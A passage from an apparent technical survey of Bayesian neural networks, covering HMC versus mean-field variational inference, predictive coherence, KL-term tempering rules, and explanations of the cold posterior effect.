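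The HMC reference therefore has some error of its own, but that error seems too small to overturn the main comparisons. Averaged over all corruptions, the accuracy of the HMC chains had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, while the mean-field network was 4.5 points more accurate. The chains agreed with one another on 86% of corrupted images and with the mean-field network on only 75%. Nobody can rule out that all three chains missed the same important region of the posterior. Kobialka et al. (2025), in *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, argue that a sampler that stays in a local region is not inherently at a disadvantage. That may be true of its predictive quality, but its samples would still not be exact.

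The NeurIPS 2021 competition on approximate inference in Bayesian deep learning ranked entries by how closely their predictions matched HMC reference predictions, measured by agreement and total variation. The winning team used a variational method, a mixture of Gaussians trained with an early version of IVON. The weak mean-field results in the table therefore do not extend to every variational method, especially when the approximate posterior can cover several solutions.

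### Architecture and the choice of reference

Sheinkman and Wade (2025) obtained results more favourable to variational inference in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, using small regression networks. They trained the networks on 500 noisy observations of the curve sin(10x)·x² and compared mean-field inference with a self-tuning form of HMC, for ReLU and sigmoid activations, at widths from 20 to 2,000 and depths from one to six hidden layers.

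With one hidden layer, HMC had the more accurate predictive mean at every width and for both activations. The mean-field sigmoid networks with 1,000 and 2,000 units reverted to the prior instead of fitting the data, as expected from the theorem by Coker and colleagues, but the ReLU networks did not revert.

At a width of 20, the error and coverage of mean-field inference generally improved with more layers, while HMC with ReLU got worse. HMC's running time rose about fifteenfold from one to six layers with ReLU and thirtyfold with the sigmoid. Even for the smallest ReLU network, one HMC run took as long as 35 mean-field runs. For wide networks, a variational Gaussian with full covariance would have taken at least a hundred times as long as HMC.

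Mean-field inference also had better coverage, the share of points that fall inside a 95% interval. HMC's intervals for the underlying curve were too narrow and contained almost none of it when the test inputs lay beyond the ends of the training range. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that HMC mixed poorly and question its status as the gold standard.

Another possible explanation is that their model assumes too little label noise. Its prior on the noise standard deviation has a scale of 0.001, while the true value appears to be 0.25. By a rough calculation, this prior would hold the estimated noise to about 0.07 even with 500 observations. An exact posterior that assumes far too little noise will have intervals that are far too narrow, and a mean-field posterior that is too wide near the data may cover the curve better by accident. Yao and colleagues warned in 2019 about this confusion between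 a bad model and bad inference.

Sheinkman and Wade trained the 20-unit ReLU network with a mean-field posterior from ten random starts. Averaging the ten predictive distributions improved accuracy and coverage beyond the training range. The averaged predictions were about as accurate as HMC's and took much less time to compute.

The benefit is less clear at a larger scale. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found that ensembles of Bayesian networks did better than ensembles of ordinary networks on out-of-distribution measures but worse on in-distribution ones.

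### Do the predictions update like Bayesian ones?

One can also test an approximation without a reference posterior by checking whether it follows certain rules that exact Bayesian inference follows whenever new data arrive.

Exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether it learns from two batches in turn or from both at once. Mean-field inference can give different posteriors, even in linear regression. In the two-weight example, the mean-field posterior has a precision of 50 across the diagonal, where the exact precision is 1. Suppose a second batch adds a precision of 98 across the diagonal, and its labels imply a slope of 1 there. Learning from both batches at once gives a slope of 98/99 ≈ 0.99. Using the mean-field posterior from the first batch as the prior for the second gives a slope of 98/148 ≈ 0.66, because that prior is too precise in a direction about which the first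 batch gave no information.

Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, looked for such failures in synthetic regression and image classification. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and SGLD all updated inconsistently and forgot old data when new data arrived in sequence. They also violated predictive coherence, the rule that a model's current prediction must equal the average of its future predictions. To take that average, one draws possible new labels z from the model's own predictions, updates the model on each, and averages the results:

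p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, D, z) p(z | D) dz

In the same example, one new label at an input of length 1 across the diagonal reduces the exact predictive variance there, excluding noise, from 1 to 0.5. The predictive mean moves by half the difference between the label and the old prediction. With a noise variance of 1, that difference has a variance of 2, so the shift in the mean has a variance of 0.5. The remaining variance and the variance of the shift add up to the original 1, as coherence requires.

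The mean-field variance barely changes, from 0.02 to 0.0198. The mean-field mean also moves by half the difference, which now has a variance of only 1.02 under the model's own predictions. This shift in the mean adds 0.255 to the variance, so the average of the updated predictions has a variance of 0.275, almost 14 times the current 0.02.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this comparison with an incoherence ratio that can be estimated for any method. The ratio divides the squared distance between the current prediction and the average updated prediction by the average squared distance of the individual updated predictions from that average. It is zero for a coherent method, and 1 when the systematic shift is as large as the typical response to the new labels.

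They estimated it on 1,000 synthetic classification tasks with three classes and 24 training points each, and updated each model on five new points. The true class probabilities came from random networks, so it was also possible to measure how far each method's predictions were from the truth:

| Method | Incoherence ratio | KL from the true probabilities (nats) | Share of decisions on which two selection rules differ |
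|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | 0 | 0.171 | 0% |
| IVON | 0.006 | 0.366 | 28% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.010 | 0.362 | 80% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.018 | 0.406 | 52% |
| Laplace, full correlations | 0.019 | 0.270 | 33% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.117 | 0.478 | 54% |

The two mean-field methods have the lowest ratios among the approximate methods in the table, but their predictions are still about twice as far from the truth as those of exact inference. Some of that gap comes from the models, because the exact baseline included two features of the true networks that the others lacked. The variational networks were also trained with T = 0.1, so the results do not show how well the ordinary ELBO performs.

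The last column concerns the choice of data in active learning. One selection rule subtracts the average entropy after the update from the entropy of the current prediction. Another subtracts it from the entropy of the average updated prediction. Under exact inference these two entropies are equal, so the rules always make the same choice. With Bayes by Backprop the rules differed on 80% of decisions, and the first led to worse predictions on average.

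The consequences were larger in an experiment with linear regression on 100 random features. Each run began with 25 labelled points and added 100 more, one at a time. With the first rule, the mean-field model chose worse data than random selection did. Its average test loss was 0.270 nats above the loss after selection with exact inference, compared with 0.156 for random selection. With the second rule, the same model's loss was only 0.008 nats above.

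This may help explain why the mean-field networks of Foong and colleagues did worse than random selection on the naval records, although those networks selected by variance, not entropy. Changing the rule does not always help. When Reason and colleagues lowered the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.1, the mean-field variances became much less accurate, and the second rule did no better than random selection (0.920 nats against 0.929).

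## Giving the KL term less weight

Reason and colleagues trained their variational networks at T = 0.1, and in 2015 Kingma and colleagues divided the KL term by 3. Researchers reduce the KL term's weight because the ordinary ELBO often leaves large networks underfitted, and for years they chose T mostly by trial and error. Since 2022 several papers have instead derived T from the sizes of the network and the dataset. In October 2026 Zhang and Randrianarisoa worked out how much such a rule can recover for one simple kind of network.

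### What a lower temperature changes

Because a lower T counts every example 1/T times, the contribution of the data to the optimal variance of a weight grows by that factor:

1/σ_j² = 1/(prior variance) + (N/T) × (average curvature of the loss in w_j)

For regression with Gaussian noise, tempering amounts to replacing the noise variance σ² with Tσ². At T = 0.01, a model treats label noise with a standard deviation of 1 as if its standard deviation were 0.1.

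The KL budget also grows by a factor of 1/T. For the classifier with a million weights and 60,000 images, every weight could have σ = 0.1 only if T were about 0.076 or lower.

At T = 1, q approximates the posterior of the stated model. At a lower temperature, it approximates the posterior of a model with more data or cleaner labels than the stated model, so the extra confidence has no basis in the observations. Lowering the temperature can still improve predictions if the KL term was holding q too close to the prior.

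### Early practice

In *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2017) put an adjustable factor on the KL term of the ELBO. They noted that a factor of 1 gives proper Bayesian inference but that other values may work better in practice. They set the factor to 0.1 with data augmentation and 0.5 without it.

Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, reached a low temperature by a different route. They used KL annealing, raising the factor on the KL term from about 0.1 to 1 during training, which would normally end at the ordinary ELBO. But they also multiplied the number of training examples in the objective by 10 for CIFAR-10 and by 5 for ImageNet, because random cropping and flipping enlarge the dataset. The 10 came from five crop positions (four corners and the centre) and two orientations. Relative to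 the real number of images, CIFAR-10 training therefore ended at T = 0.1. Without the extra factor, augmentation gave slightly worse results than they expected and affected calibration. The factor's exact value mattered little, and they wrote that the effect needed more theoretical work.

Data augmentation is a doubtful reason to give the KL term less weight. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) points out that altered copies of one photograph are not independent examples. Treating them as independent overstates the sample size, and in a simple worked example the correction is to give the data less weight, with T above 1. With a single copy per image, the best T is 1. The benefit that Osawa and colleagues saw may have come from the larger KL budget. Counting each CIFAR-10 image ten times raises the budget from about 115,000 nats to 1.15 million, which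 would help an underfitted network even without augmentation.

### Scaling with the number of units

Huix and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for tempering in 2022. Their network has one hidden layer of M units, and its output is the average of the units' contributions:

f(x) = (1/M) Σ_j a_j h(b_j, x)

Here b_j are the incoming weights of unit j, a_j are its outgoing weights, and h is the activation. This network divides by M, whereas the networks in the collapse theorem of Coker and colleagues divide by √M. Dividing by M makes the prior predictive itself shrink to zero as the network widens, because the random contributions cancel.

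In this setting they proved that the KL term of the optimal mean-field q goes to zero as M grows, for both squared error and classification loss. The result covers ReLU networks, which can avoid the collapse when the output is divided by √M. When the output is divided by M, a q that fits the data has to shift each output weight by a fixed amount, so its KL term grows with M.

The rule for T follows from comparing how the two parts of the objective grow. The expected loss is a sum over N examples, and its size does not depend on the width. The KL term is a sum over M units, so it grows in proportion to M if each unit moves a fixed distance from its prior. Choosing

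T = kN/M

with a constant k makes both parts proportional to N. Huix and colleagues show that the tempered ELBO then differs from a limiting objective by at most a constant times N/M.

Under the limiting objective, the network's output for a given input is no longer random, because a very wide network averages so many independent units that the noise in their weights cancels. Training then minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for each unit that moves away from the prior. The distribution q also does not narrow as observations accumulate, because T rises with N and the factor N/T in the variance formula stays at M/k. Huix and colleagues conclude that this q has no connection to the usual Bayesian posterior and advise treating its uncertainty estimates with care.

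Their experiments used Bayes by Backprop on a ReLU network with one hidden layer for MNIST and on a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, with five runs for each value of k. At large k the networks underfitted, with low accuracy and a high negative log-likelihood. At small k they were accurate and confident. The expected calibration error was low at both ends and higher in between, where confidence had dropped faster than accuracy. This makes calibration error a poor guide for choosing T.

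They also compared the entropy of the network's predictions on CIFAR-10 test images and on photographs of house numbers. At very small k, the network was confident on the CIFAR-10 images, while its entropies on the house numbers were widely spread. Raising k increased the entropy on both, but more on the house numbers. At very large k, the network was equally unsure about all the images.

### Weighting the likelihood by D/N

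Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, propose a rule that applies to any architecture. For a model with D weights and N examples, they multiply the expected log-likelihood by D/N and leave the KL term unchanged, which is the same as setting T = N/D. They intend the rule for models with far more weights than examples and for a q in which all weights share one variance σ_q², which is even simpler than the mean-field Gaussian.

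Their proofs concern regression on random Fourier features. These are cosines with random frequencies, and a weighted sum of many of them approximates a Gaussian process. Only the weights of the sum are random, each with a N(0, 1) prior. Let v be the prior variance of the function at any input and σ² the noise variance. The optimal shared variance is then approximately

ordinary ELBO: σ_q² = D / (D + Nv/σ²)

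reweighted by D/N: σ_q² = 1 / (1 + v/σ²)

As D grows with N fixed, the first expression approaches 1, the prior variance, so the data have less and less effect on the width of q. The second expression does not depend on D and stays below 1. With 20 examples, v = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the ordinary ELBO gives a variance of 0.34 for 1,024 weights and 0.998 for a million. The reweighted objective gives 0.0099 in both cases.

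The exact posterior variance of the function at a training input with no neighbours is also 0.0099, so the rule works well for isolated training points. But under this q every input has about the same predictive variance, whereas the exact variance far from the data is 1, about 100 times larger. If all 20 observations were at a single input, the exact variance there would be about 0.0005, but the reweighted q would still give 0.0099. Harvey and colleagues fitted 20 noisy points from a sine curve with 1,024 features, learning v and σ² along with q. The reweighted fit came closest to the exact posterior near the data, but it underestimated the variance further away.

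Their evidence for neural networks is empirical. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. The q that maximised the ordinary ELBO classified 28.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 87.3% for the q that maximised the reweighted objective. During training with the ordinary ELBO, the KL term fell towards zero while the expected log-likelihood did not visibly improve.

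The KL budget explains why this run had to fail. A thousand labels in ten classes allow a KL of at most 2,300 nats, and the network has about 24 million weights, so the average weight gets about 0.0001 nats. Reweighting sets T to about 1/24,000, which raises the limit to 2.3 nats per weight. That is enough to narrow each weight's standard deviation to about 6% of its prior value. For a ten-class problem, the rule gives the same limit for every N and D.

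Another possible explanation is that the ELBO is too loose a bound on the evidence to select models. Harvey and colleagues suspected this, so they also tried a tighter bound, which averages 50 draws from q inside the logarithm. It was only slightly higher than the ELBO and still favoured the q with 28.6% accuracy. More draws would tighten the bound further, but 50 is already near the practical limit for a network of this size.

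### Learning the prior during training

The D/N rule is mainly meant to avoid a hyperparameter search. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the distance of the weights from their pretrained values, and the strength of the penalty strongly affects the result. Training data alone can't determine the best strength, because the training loss is always lowest with no penalty. Practitioners therefore hold out some of the data and train once for each candidate value.

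In variational inference, the strength of the penalty is the reciprocal of the prior variance, which appears in the KL term. If the prior has its mean at the pretrained weights and one variance for all of them, the best prior variance for a given q has a closed form:

prior variance = σ_q² + average of (mean weight − pretrained weight)²

Harvey and colleagues apply this update once per epoch. Blundell and colleagues tried learning the prior through the ELBO in 2015 and reported worse results. With the ordinary ELBO, q is already falling back to the prior when an update like this is applied.

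On all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the usual grid of 36 penalty settings and four learning rates meant 144 training runs of 37 minutes each, or 88.5 hours. The reweighted objective needed four runs, one for each learning rate, and took 2.2 hours. The table compares the two on ResNet-50. Each value is an average over three training sets, and the last two columns compare the calibration of the ordinary and reweighted ELBO:

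| Training images | Accuracy, grid search | Accuracy, reweighted | Negative log-likelihood, grid search | Negative log-likelihood, reweighted | Calibration error, ordinary ELBO | Calibration error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.249 | 0.117 |
| 1,000 | 88.7% | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.261 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 95.4% | 95.1% | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.435 | 0.033 |
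| 50,000 | 97.3% | 96.8% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.023 | 0.018 |

The grid search trains a single value for each weight, so it is not a Bayesian method, yet its negative log-likelihood is better at every size and its accuracy is nearly equal. Results elsewhere are mixed. With a vision transformer and 510 photographs of flowers, the reweighted objective reached 80.5% accuracy and the grid search 85.8%. With the language model BERT and 400 news articles, the reweighted objective reached 87.8% and the grid search 85.1%.

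These results support the rule as a fast way to obtain an accurate classifier. They provide less evidence about uncertainty, since using the mean weights alone gave about the same accuracy as averaging ten draws from q, and the paper reports no calibration error for the grid search.

### How fast T must fall as a network widens

Both rules make T inversely proportional to the size of the network. Zhang and Randrianarisoa ask whether that is the right rate when the output is divided by √M, as in the NNGP limit, and training adjusts both layers. They study linear networks with one hidden layer of M units, d inputs, n observations and noise variance σ², with normalised inputs. The temperature follows a schedule

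T = τ/M^c

with constants τ and c, and the benchmark is the exact posterior of the infinitely wide network at T = 1.

At every temperature, as at T = 1, extreme over-pruning leaves at most one unit with nonzero means, though lowering T can strengthen that unit. The predictive mean therefore comes from at most one unit, while all M units contribute to the variance. The mean and variance also respond to tempering at different rates.

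For the mean, suppose the network is to produce a vector of slopes w, one slope per input. Let R be the least-squares slopes and α = n/σ². The trade-off is the one in the example with two data points, except that T now multiplies the KL term:

1. Producing w raises the KL term by at least √(dM) ‖w‖.
2. The expected log-likelihood rises by at most α ‖R‖ ‖w‖.
3. No slope is worthwhile if T √(dM) is at least α ‖R‖, that is, if T ≥ τ*/√M with τ* = α ‖R‖/√d.

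The mean can therefore move away from its prior value of zero only if T falls at least as fast as 1/√M. At that rate (c = 1/2), the mean is the least-squares prediction times (1 − τ/τ*). If T falls faster, the mean approaches the least-squares prediction.

The variance depends on how the prior precision compares with the precision added by the data. If each output weight has prior variance 1/M, its prior precision is M, and the data add about α/T. If T falls more slowly than 1/M, the prior precision dominates as the network widens, and the variance returns to its prior value. The two precisions remain comparable only at c = 1.

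The simulation used 40 observations with two inputs and a noise variance of 20, which makes τ* about 2.91. At T = 1 every mean is already zero for networks with nine or more units. Zhang and Randrianarisoa computed the optimal q for widths from 16 to 268 million by solving the optimality conditions numerically, so noisy gradients play no part. The last column gives the limiting mean and variance of the output at one test input, where the prior has mean 0 and variance 0.5:

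| Schedule | Limiting mean | Limiting variance | Mean and variance at the test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| c < 1/2 | prior | prior | 0 and 0.5 |
| c = 1/2, τ ≥ τ* | prior | prior | 0 and 0.5 |
| c = 1/2, τ < τ* | (1 − τ/τ*) × least squares | prior | 1.026 and 0.5 (τ = 1.45) |
| 1/2 < c < 1 | least squares | prior | 2.051 and 0.5 |
| c = 1 | least squares | between zero and the prior, depending on τ | 2.051 and 0.25 (τ = 2.62) |
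| c > 1 | least squares | zero | 2.051 and 0 |
| exact posterior at T = 1 | | | 1.026 and 0.25 |

One schedule recovers the exact mean and another the exact variance, but no schedule of this form recovers both. At a width of 1,024, the formulas give T ≈ 0.045 for the mean and T ≈ 0.0026 for the variance, and the gap widens in proportion to √M. Setting T low enough to correct the variance amounts to assuming the labels have almost no noise, so the mean follows them completely.

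At the largest width, every curve was within 0.01 of its limit except the variances at c = 0.95 and c = 1.05. At c = 0.95, the variance fell to 0.29 at a width of about 1,000, close to the exact 0.25, then rose to 0.356 at a width of 268 million. So a schedule can give nearly the exact variance at ordinary widths and still drift away from it as the network grows.

The exact posterior is the benchmark here, but its mean is not always closer to the truth than the least-squares prediction. The slopes that generated the data give a true value of 1.56 at the test input, roughly halfway between the two. With such noisy labels, a single dataset can't show which predicts better on average.

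Tempering the exact posterior of the infinitely wide network would only do harm, because under any schedule with c above 0 its mean would go to the least-squares prediction and its variance to zero. A low T in variational inference therefore partly compensates for the independence assumption, and how low T should be depends on the family of q.

### What this implies for the D/N rule

The linear network has M(d + 1) weights, so with the prior held fixed the D/N rule gives T = n/(M(d + 1)). This is the schedule with c = 1 and τ = n/(d + 1). The limiting mean is then the least-squares prediction, and Zhang and Randrianarisoa show that the limiting variance exceeds the exact variance once n is at least (d + 1)². For the simulated data τ would be 13.3, and their formulas give a mean of 2.051, twice the exact value, and a variance of 0.41, about 65% too large.

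More observations do not fix the variance, because under this rule N/T always equals the number of weights and the sample size drops out of the formula for the limiting variance. The limiting variance is 0.41 with either 40 or 40,000 observations, while the exact variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0005. The formula for the shared variance in the Fourier-feature model contains neither N nor D, so that variance doesn't change with sample size either. A q from the D/N rule can fit the data well, but in these models the width of its predictions depends on the noise level and not on the amount of data.

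It is harder to say how much this matters for the classifiers that Harvey and colleagues fine-tuned, because their priors are centred on pretrained weights and adapt during training, and their networks are nonlinear. Fitting the labels as if they had no noise probably does little harm on CIFAR-10, where few labels are wrong. It could do much more harm on medical or survey data with unreliable labels, which their experiments do not include. Zhang and Randrianarisoa leave open whether nonlinear or deeper networks behave the same way, and whether gradient descent reaches the optimum their theorems describe.

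The obvious alternative is to cool the whole posterior, but nobody has worked out which temperatures, if any, would restore a mean that has collapsed to the prior.

### The reweighted objective as a bound

The ordinary ELBO is a lower bound on the log evidence, which is why people use it to compare models and to learn priors. Reweighting changes the quantity that it bounds. Zhang and Randrianarisoa give the tempered counterpart of the evidence,

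Z_T = ∫ p(data | w)^(1/T) p(w) dw

and the tempered objective is a lower bound on T ln Z_T. For T below 1, T ln Z_T is never smaller than the log evidence, and it rises towards the best log-likelihood that any setting of the weights achieves as T goes to zero.

In the one-weight model (y = 2 at x = 1, with all variances 1) the log evidence is −2.27. At T = ½ the maximum of the tempered objective is −1.86, so the tempered objective is not a lower bound on the log evidence. The q that maximizes it has an ordinary ELBO of −2.41, which is worse than the exact posterior's −2.27. The ordinary ELBO is still a lower bound for any q, so one can compute it after tempered training, but for a large network it may be extremely low.

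Harvey and colleagues describe their objective as the ordinary ELBO for a dataset that contains D/N copies of every example. In the ResNet-50 run, that dataset has about 24,000 copies of each of 1,000 images. The objective is a valid bound for this imaginary dataset, but a prior that suits 24 million independent examples may not suit 1,000.

Their formulas for the Fourier-feature model also reveal how far one can push the reweighting when the noise variance σ² is learned. With more weights than examples, some setting of the means fits every label exactly. If σ² then shrinks towards zero, the reweighted objective changes as

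½ (D − N/T) ln σ²

apart from terms that stay bounded. When N/T is larger than D, this expression goes to plus infinity, and training would drive the estimated noise to zero. At T = N/D the coefficient vanishes. In this model the D/N rule is thus the strongest reweighting that does not reward the model for treating its labels as perfect. For image classifiers, which have no noise variance to learn, Harvey and colleagues report a related failure. With a weight far above D/N, the learned penalty on the weights all but disappeared, as it would if one chose the penalty by the training loss.

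## Why cooled posteriors predict better

The rules for T in the previous section treat a low temperature as a correction for the mean-field approximation. But low temperatures have also improved the predictions of samplers that make no such approximation. If the prior and the likelihood describe how the data arose, the exact posterior at T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. So if a lower temperature consistently predicts better, either the inference is inaccurate or the model is wrong.

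### The 2020 experiments

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues named this the cold posterior effect in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). They sampled weights with Langevin dynamics, which simulates a moving particle like HMC but adds friction and random kicks. The temperature sets the size of the kicks, and without them the basic algorithm is ordinary SGD with momentum. To save computation, they used minibatch gradients and left out HMC's accept-or-reject step.

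Their main test used a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with a N(0, 1) prior on every weight. They ran the sampler for 1,500 epochs and averaged the predictions of 27 networks. At T = 1 the average was 88.2% accurate, while a single network trained with SGD reached 92.2%. Accuracy and log-likelihood both improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the average did better than the SGD network. Because they cooled the whole posterior, using T = 0.0001 is equivalent to counting every image 10,000 times and shrinking the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. On the IMDB film reviews, accuracy was 82.0% at T = 1, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

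They then looked for errors in the sampling. In a correct simulation the particle's momentum follows a known distribution. On CIFAR-10, 98.9% of their momentum readings fell inside a range that should contain 99%. For small networks on data generated from the prior, the sampler agreed with HMC, and both predicted best at T = 1. Changing the minibatch size from 32 to 256 left the best temperature below 1. They estimated by extrapolation that averaging infinitely many sampled networks would lower the negative log-likelihood at T = 1 from 0.358 to 0.341, which is still worse than at low temperatures.

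Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier sampling studies by other groups that used a temperature T below 1, at least two of them by accident.

### The reply from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues used their HMC sampler to repeat the film-review experiment at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, with 40 samples at each. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at T = 1, although colder posteriors had slightly lower calibration error. They also ran the 2020 code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, so the earlier 82.0% may be partly due to the sampler's settings.

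With the same code they did reproduce the effect on CIFAR-10. They then switched off data augmentation and replaced batch normalisation with the per-image normalisation from their HMC runs:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Negative log-likelihood, T = 1 | Negative log-likelihood, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
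| per image | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| per image | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling improves predictions when the training data are augmented and worsens them otherwise, regardless of normalisation. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the effect is largely an artifact of augmentation. But the best predictions in the table still come from cooled posteriors. With batch normalisation, augmentation adds only half a point of accuracy at T = 1 but almost six points at T = 0.1, so anyone who wants the benefit of augmentation has a reason to cool the posterior.

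The evidence is limited because the runs in the table use the 2020 sampler, not HMC. They also cover only two temperatures, so they can't rule out a best value between 0.1 and 1. When Wenzel and colleagues ran the network without augmentation or batch normalisation, accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.02 and 87.1% at T = 1, and the negative log-likelihoods were nearly equal (0.393 and 0.392).

### How augmentation weakens the likelihood

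Training code usually replaces each image with a new altered copy every time the image is used, so over many epochs the objective contains the average of the copies' log-likelihoods. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* that this average is not the log of a valid likelihood, because the resulting probabilities need not add up to one.

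Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one copy of a photograph and 0.5 on another, with "dog" as the only alternative. Averaging the log probabilities and exponentiating gives √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 for cat and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22 for dog, which add up to 0.89 instead of 1. A valid model could average the probabilities, which gives 0.70 and 0.30, or average the network's outputs before converting them into probabilities, which gives 0.75 and 0.25.

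Nabarro and colleagues built two valid versions of the likelihood. In one setting, each image had a small fixed set of augmented copies, so they could compute the likelihood exactly. The cold posterior effect persisted, so an invalid likelihood can't be the whole explanation.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, give a different account, in which augmentation makes the likelihood too weak. Averaging the log-likelihoods of K copies is the same as multiplying their likelihoods after raising each to the power 1/K, so each copy counts as 1/K of an observation. If the network gave all copies the same output, together they would count as exactly one observation, and no correction would be necessary. If the network treated them as unrelated images, it would learn from each as if at a temperature of K, and cooling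 to 1/K would undo this. Real networks fall somewhere in between. (Counting every copy as a full observation, the mistake described in the previous section, has the opposite effect.)

This account fits the table, where cooling helps only with augmentation. It does not explain a cold posterior effect in models trained without augmentation.

### Too much assumed label noise

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, suggested that common priors imply much noisier labels than image benchmarks contain. Two people labelling the same CIFAR-10 photograph will nearly always agree, and a good model should reflect that.

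They show the consequence in Gaussian process regression, where inference is exact. They drew 100 points from a known Gaussian process and added label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the correct noise level in the model, the best temperature was 1. When the model assumed a standard deviation of 1, the best temperature was below 1, and when it assumed 0.01, the best temperature was above 1. Their version of cooling multiplies the whole predictive variance by T, including the label noise, so it compensates for an assumed noise level that is too high.

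A classifier has no noise parameter to set. Kapoor and colleagues consider a prior under which all possible class probabilities for an image are equally plausible. With the standard likelihood, after one label in a problem with 100 classes, the expected probability of the observed class is only 2/101, about 2%. Tempering the likelihood at T = 0.01 counts the label 100 times and raises this to 101/200, about 50%. The prior over a network's weights does not make all class probabilities equally plausible, so a real network may be more or less confident than this.

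Adlam and colleagues also found a cold posterior effect in an NNGP classifier trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They sampled the function values directly, without a variational posterior or minibatch gradients. This is good evidence that the effect can come from the model, although sampling so many function values is difficult and they had no exact reference to check their samples against.

This appears to conflict with the HMC study, which found T = 1 adequate, at least on the film reviews. The scale of the prior may resolve the conflict. In a classifier, a wider prior over the outputs produces more confident networks, which leave less room for label noise. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that their wide priors imply a strong belief in confident classifiers. Individual HMC samples were indeed often overconfident, as described earlier, but their average was not.

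Kapoor and colleagues propose replacing the standard likelihood with one based on the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities, which has an explicit setting for label noise. They report that at T = 1 this likelihood matches or exceeds the performance of tempering, even with data augmentation. Someone still has to choose the noise setting, as they would the temperature, but it is easier to interpret because they can check it against what they know about the labels.

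### Curated labels

Aitchison attributes the clean labels in benchmarks to curation, since the makers of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet kept only images whose class was clear. In a simplified model of this process, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If the network predicts that one labeller will choose "cat" with probability p, the probability that all S labellers choose "cat" is p^S. Each label in the dataset therefore represents S matching labels, and using p^S as the likelihood is the same as tempering at T = 1/S.

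Aitchison tested this in three ways with a Langevin sampler:

- About 50 people have labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Networks trained on these images with one label each showed a strong cold posterior effect. With all 50 labels the effect almost vanished.
- In a set of galaxy photographs that volunteers had classified, Aitchison compared 12,500 random images with the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Lowering T changed the test error and the test log-likelihood by a factor of about 3 on the curated images and by only about 20% on the random ones.
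- Adding wrong labels to CIFAR-10 weakened the effect and eventually reversed it.

The first result is less informative than it looks, because fifty labels per image make the likelihood about 50 times stronger. That is nearly the same as setting T = 1/50, so it would reduce the benefit of cooling whatever causes that benefit. The galaxy comparison is better evidence, because both sets had one label per image and the same augmentation.

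In an experiment with synthetic data, Aitchison generated labels from a Gaussian process and discarded the inputs on which the simulated labellers disagreed. When the test data were filtered the same way, the best temperature fell roughly as 1/S, where S is the number of labellers. When the test data also included the ambiguous inputs, the best temperature stayed near 1. This suggests that a cold classifier that does well on a curated test set may have no advantage on the unfiltered images it is used on.

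Curation alone also can't explain the results in the table, because the CIFAR-10 images were equally curated with and without augmentation. Aitchison expects several causes to contribute and warns that needing very low temperatures may indicate problems with the inference or the prior.

### Badly chosen priors

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was the cause. They drew networks from the N(0, 1) prior and ran them on the CIFAR-10 training images. Each network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image, which is an implausible belief to hold before seeing the data. But cooled posteriors still predicted better at every prior variance they tried.

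Starting in 2021, Fortuin and colleagues tested other shapes of prior. Heavy-tailed priors, which allow a few very large weights, reduced the cold posterior effect in some networks, according to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). Kapoor and colleagues note that these priors did not remove the effect in convolutional networks with data augmentation. Nabarro and colleagues found that a prior that correlates neighbouring weights of an image filter improved the accuracy of a residual network on CIFAR-10 but made the effect larger, so a prior that improves accuracy does not necessarily bring the best temperature closer to 1.

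The HMC results of Izmailov and colleagues also give little evidence that the Gaussian prior is the problem. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic prior, which has heavier tails. Performance was good over a wide range of prior variances.

*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors alone. So the effect may not have a single cause, and explaining it in a given case means identifying which causes are present.

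### Underfitting

Under each explanation so far, the T = 1 posterior fits the training data less closely than it should. The thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to a cold posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits.

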